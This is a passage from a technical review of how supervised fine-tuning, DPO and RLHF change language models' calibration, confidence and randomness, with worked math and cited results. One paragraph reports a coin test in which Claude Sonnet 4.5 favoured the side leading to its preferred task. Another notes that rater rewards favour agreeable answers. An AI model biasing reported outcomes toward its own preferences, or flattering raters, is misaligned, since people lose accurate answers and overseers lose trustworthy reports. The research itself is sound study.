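Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning on instructions, and that fine-tuned model after DPO. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated on full-sentence answers, while the base and supervised versions were better calibrated. Their theory predicts this, because supervised fine-tuning keeps the log loss and DPO doesn't. However, the comparison covers only one model lineage, and the DPO version also had more training than the other two.

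Most of the miscalibrated post-trained models in the wider set of tests were overconfident. The exception was school math problems, where the models were underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning. Writing out their reasoning on harder math problems made them overconfident.

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. They sampled 12 answers to each question and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, expecting more variation when the model was likely to be wrong. This measure separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.875 for the base model and 0.792 for the chat model. When they divided the 12 samples among six phrasings of each question, the base model's AUC hardly changed (0.881), but the chat model's rose to 0.836.

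The lower AUC doesn't prove the chat model lost information. Suppose a base model gives its top answers to two questions probabilities of 0.90 and 0.97. Twelve samples will all match the top answer 28% of the time on the first question and 69% on the second. If post-training raises these probabilities to 0.996 and 0.9998, the samples will nearly always agree on both questions, and it will take many more samples to tell the questions apart.

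Sharpening also exaggerates differences between phrasings. If an answer has a probability of 0.55 under one phrasing and 0.45 under another, raising the probabilities to the power 2.5 and rescaling changes them to 0.62 and 0.38. This could explain why different phrasings helped the chat model more.

Newer models also have large calibration errors. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports ECEs of 10.8% for the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, 16.7% for Qwen2.5 14B and 23.8% for Gemma 3 27B. But the loss of calibration isn't universal, since post-training improved the calibration of both Qwen2.5 models in the study of user intents.

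Little is public about the calibration of the leading models of 2026. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reviewed the reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. Old benchmarks would also be a weak test of such models, because a model that gets 95% of the questions right can be overconfident by at most 5 percentage points on average, however it was trained.

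### How a reward changes the odds

RLHF usually maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $\pi$ is the distribution being trained, $p$ is the starting model's distribution, $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The solution is

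$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes one line. Substituting this formula turns the objective into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$. The odds between two answers $a$ and $b$ are then

$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)}=\frac{p(a\mid x)}{p(b\mid x)}\;e^{[r(x,a)-r(x,b)]/\beta}$$

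Suppose the starting model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, and the reward for "yes" is higher by 1. With $\beta=0.5$, the probability of "yes" rises to 0.945. With $\beta=0.1$, "no" comes up only about twice in 100,000 answers. The starting model's probabilities still affect the result, but a large enough difference in reward can outweigh them.

If two answers earn the same reward, their odds don't change at all. An ideally trained model would therefore keep the starting model's proportions among answers that score equally well. (The starting model is normally one that has already had supervised fine-tuning, so these may not be the base model's proportions.)

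DPO aims at the same solution. The formula also has the same form as the adjustments in Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, which multiply the probabilities of some responses by an exponential factor. Pretraining should make such an adjustment only if it lowers the log loss, while RLHF makes one because it raises the reward, even if the log loss goes up.

Supervised fine-tuning still rewards matching frequencies, but those of the fine-tuning set. If 95% of the responses to some request in that set are the same, the best prediction is to give that response a probability of 0.95, however rare it was in the pretraining text. This fits the earlier finding that, after supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 2's entropy no longer matches its loss on the pretraining mixture.

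Even a reward that depends only on correctness can cause overconfidence. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, and "yes" is right for 70% of the questions that the model can't tell apart. The expected reward is 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no". With $\beta=1/3$, training multiplies the odds of "yes" by $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3, which raises its probability from 0.70 to 0.89. This increases the expected reward, but "yes" is still right only 70% of the time.

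### What a temperature can restore

The change in this example is almost the same as a change of temperature. Raising 0.7 and 0.3 to the power 2.5 gives 0.410 and 0.049, which rescale to 0.89 and 0.11. A temperature of 2.5 divides the logits by 2.5, which restores exactly 0.7 and 0.3.

In the reward example, the same temperature lowers 0.89 to 0.69. If "yes" had started at 0.90, the reward would have raised it to 0.99, and the temperature would lower it to 0.86. One temperature can therefore nearly undo the effect of a reward for correctness.

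Kadavath and colleagues found this pattern in a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model looked very miscalibrated at first, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed its calibration on three different evaluations. They also note that RLHF models in earlier tests of gender bias had scored much like a base model at a lower temperature. They warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't correct.

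The repair shows that the RLHF model still had useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong. Raising probabilities to a power keeps their order and scales every difference between logits by the same factor, so no information is lost. If post-training had made the model equally certain of everything, no temperature could have restored the differences between easy and hard questions.

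Luo and colleagues found that fitting a single temperature using the correct answers cut the ECE from 10.8% to 1.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 16.7% to 2.3% for Qwen2.5 14B. They also tested an earlier method that needs no answer key. It chooses the temperature that best matches the post-trained model's confidence to the base model's, using only questions where both give the same answer. This left ECEs of 7.8% for Llama and 5.1% for Qwen, so matching the base model's confidence on those questions didn't give the best calibration overall.

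The paper's own method adds a second target, based on how the model's confidence changes from layer to layer, and reached 2.9% and 2.4%. For Gemma 3 27B, it cut the ECE from 23.8% to 5.2%, while the earlier method cut it to 16.8%.

A low ECE after such a repair shows only that confidence and accuracy match on average, not that the model has recovered the base model's probability for each question.

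A temperature also can't undo a reward that favours some answers for reasons unrelated to how probable they were. Suppose raters like agreeable answers, and this multiplies the odds of "yes" by 8 on every question:

| Question | "Yes" before | "Yes" after | "Yes" after, at temperature 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

A higher temperature moves both probabilities towards 0.5, but it can't return the answer to question B to its original probability, which was below 0.5. Dividing the odds by 8 would restore both original probabilities, so the information isn't necessarily lost. But that correction requires knowing what the reward favoured and by how much, which can vary from prompt to prompt with a real reward model.

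*Calibrating Language Models With Adaptive Temperature Scaling* introduces a method that predicts a separate temperature for each token, because the shift in calibration after RLHF varies. It reports improvements of 10–50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. Separate temperatures would have added little if RLHF had sharpened every prediction equally.

Some models are so confident that rescaling their confidence may do little. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that, on MMLU, GPT-4o mini returned a confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% of questions and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. If these values are exactly 1, no temperature can separate those questions. GPT-4o's ECE on MMLU was 4.8% after a fitted correction, so its confidence on the other questions was still useful.

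### Random numbers, games and poems

Exam questions have one right answer, so they can't show what happens when many answers are equally good. West and Potts (2025) tested this case in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, using the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. They compared each base model with four post-trained versions: Meta's own Instruct model and three models from the open Tulu project, trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, with DPO, or with a full recipe that also includes reinforcement learning.

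Each model was asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. The base models' answers were fairly close to an even distribution, though further from it than real random draws. Most of the post-trained models were at least ten times further away by a standard statistical measure. All four post-trained models favoured 7, and Meta's Instruct model chose it most of the time. The supervised version was the least uneven.

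The base models' most common answer was also 7, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing preference. Sharpening could do this. For example, if a base model gave 7 a probability of 0.15 and each of the other numbers 0.085, raising the probabilities to the fourth power and renormalizing would raise the probability of 7 to about a half. But West and Potts report that the problem persists when they use temperature to account for differences in entropy, so sharpening is probably not the whole explanation.

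Sequences of ten random numbers are harder still to explain by sharpening. A random sequence usually has about three repeats, and only about 1 in 650 has none. The base models' sequences also most often had three repeats, while those from every post-trained model most often had none. The base models therefore had at most a weak tendency to avoid repeats, which left little for sharpening to exaggerate. People asked for random numbers also favour 7 and avoid repeats, so the post-trained models may have moved towards human habits while becoming less random.

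West and Potts also had the models play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that had access to their probabilities. The program always played the best reply to the model's most likely move, so predictable models lost more. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
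|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |
| Even choice | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |

The supervised version came closest to the base model in three of the four columns, which agrees with the comparison of Mistral versions. It still did much worse than the base model at hide-and-seek. This is consistent with the theory, because log loss only makes a model match the corpus it was last trained on, and a set of helpful responses may contain few unpredictable choices.

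In rock-paper-scissors, the post-trained models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. The base models showed no such consistent pattern. Using a single temperature for every round wouldn't remove a bias that depends on the result of the last round.

Some of these biases may come from human preferences. Human judges compared four-line poems from the 70B base model and two post-trained versions, in four contests of 15 poems each. The base model wrote the most original poem in every contest but never the most pleasant one. The judges' overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). The sample is small, but a reward based on preferences like these would favour pleasant poems even if they were rare in the training text.

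### Narrowing, sharpening or no longer predicting

The three explanations make different predictions:

| | One persona gains weight | The distribution becomes sharper | The reward decides the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions the model is unsure about | Little change | Overconfidence | Depends on the reward |
| Questions on which writers disagree | Moves towards that persona's answer | Moves towards the most common answer | Moves towards the rewarded answer |
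| Most probable answer | Can change | Stays the same | Can change |
| Effect of one suitable temperature | Doesn't restore the base model | Restores the base model | Usually doesn't restore it |

GPT-4's exam results count against the idea that post-training only gave one persona more weight. If every plausible writer of an answer key gives the correct letter, giving one of them more weight doesn't change how unsure the model is about which letter is correct. A persona with predictable misconceptions could make the model confidently wrong, but then the model's exam scores should have fallen, and on average they didn't.

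The Mistral comparison supports the same conclusion. The supervised and DPO versions both learned to act as an assistant, so both should have given more weight to an assistant persona. Calibration was still much worse after DPO, so although both versions may well have narrowed toward that persona, the narrowing doesn't seem to be what damaged calibration.

Sharpening explains the exam results much better, and the fact that one temperature worked on three evaluations is good evidence for it. But it can't explain changes in the most probable answer, because raising probabilities to a power never changes their order. Luo and colleagues studied such changes by measuring the probabilities of the answer letters at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and its post-trained version.

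When the two models chose the same letter, their probabilities stayed similar from layer to layer, and the post-trained model was overconfident at the end. When they chose different letters, their probabilities diverged sharply at an intermediate layer. Some divergence was inevitable because Luo and colleagues selected these questions for their different answers, but it began well before the output. Post-training seems to have sharpened the probabilities on questions where the models agree and changed something else on the rest.

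The math results are also evidence against uniform sharpening. Post-trained models that wrote out their reasoning were underconfident on school problems and overconfident on harder ones, so a temperature that improved calibration on one set would worsen it on the other. But base models are also underconfident when they write out their reasoning, so post-training may not have caused all of this miscalibration.

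The best evidence that some outputs are no longer predictions is the coin test of Marks and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the side that led to its preferred task, while its base model typically didn't. Sharpening, which raises each probability to a power and rescales the results, would leave an even split even. If the base model had favoured one side by 51% to 49%, it would take a power of about 112 to reach the 88% to 1% that Claude gave in one case. A persona's preference for a certain task could explain the direction of the bias, but a pure predictor would have no reason to give the preferred side a higher probability unless it treated the scene as fiction.

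Under the KL formula, an RLHF model still predicts, in a sense, which answers readers will approve. Suppose the starting model writes many answers, and readers approve each one with a probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Then $\pi^*$ is exactly the distribution of the approved answers. In the exam example, 0.89 is the share of approved answers that say "yes", but it no longer indicates how often "yes" is correct.

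These explanations can all be partly true of the same model. The evidence favours sharpening with some changes of answer on exam questions, and rewards or new training text that made particular outputs more likely on random numbers and coin flips.

### Stated confidence

If RLHF distorts the probabilities a model assigns to answers, its written confidence might be a better guide. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) studied this possibility in *Just Ask for Calibration*. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites their work as evidence that written confidence is sometimes better calibrated than raw probabilities in instruction-tuned models.

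This can happen even if the written numbers don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time and gives its answers an average probability of 0.97. Its calibration error is 0.22. If it wrote "85%" after every answer, the error of its written confidence would be only 0.10. A model can therefore score well just by learning to write moderate numbers.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) measured written confidence after training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. On one set of questions, a model got 11% of its direct answers right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.884, which means its average confidence was about 99%. The AUC was 0.502, so its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

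A variant of PPO with a calibrated reward lowered the ECE on all three question sets, from 0.884 to 0.839, from 0.068 to 0.027 and from 0.173 to 0.121. The AUC rose to 0.570 on the hardest set but fell slightly on the other two. The variant mostly made the model's confidence less extreme, and did less to make it higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

The conversation can also raise a model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. Since the answer is equally correct in both cases, their confidence may reflect a prediction about how the assistant is likely to respond, which depends on who gave the answer, rather than a prediction about the facts.

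Reinforcement learning doesn't have to cause overconfidence. Suppose the reward for writing confidence $c$ is 1 minus the squared difference between $c$ and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For answers that are right 70% of the time, the expected reward is 0.79 for writing 70%, 0.75 for writing 90% and 0.70 for writing 100%. Training on this reward would favour calibrated statements, just as log loss favours calibrated probabilities.

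### Whether the loss supports the mixture view

The KL formula implies that a base model would lose its calibration in the same way whether or not it had a faithful mixture. The loss therefore doesn't show that RLHF destroyed such a mixture, though it is sometimes taken as a sign of this. Suppose one base model distinguishes the writers behind its training text and another blends them into one average writer, but both give the same calibrated probabilities to the answer letters on an exam. If they receive the same rewards with the same penalty, the formula gives them identical probabilities after training, so both become equally overconfident.

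Calibration mostly survived supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the log loss, but got worse under DPO, which replaces it. This is some evidence that log loss made the base model calibrated, but it doesn't show whether log loss also gave the model the right weights on different sources.

The results on random numbers and games are more relevant to mixtures, because they show that base models can produce a variety of outputs that post-training often removes. But producing varied outputs is much easier than producing them in the right proportions. The base models favoured 7 and were predictable enough to lose at rock-paper-scissors. West and Potts also compared them with an even choice rather than with frequencies in the training text.

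The proposed experiment with two fictional assistants, John and Sam, would be a better test if the reward favoured both characters equally over everyone else. At the KL solution, the ratio between them should then be the same as before post-training. If the ratio didn't match the corpus, either pretraining or post-training could be the cause, so the researchers would also need to measure the ratio before post-training.
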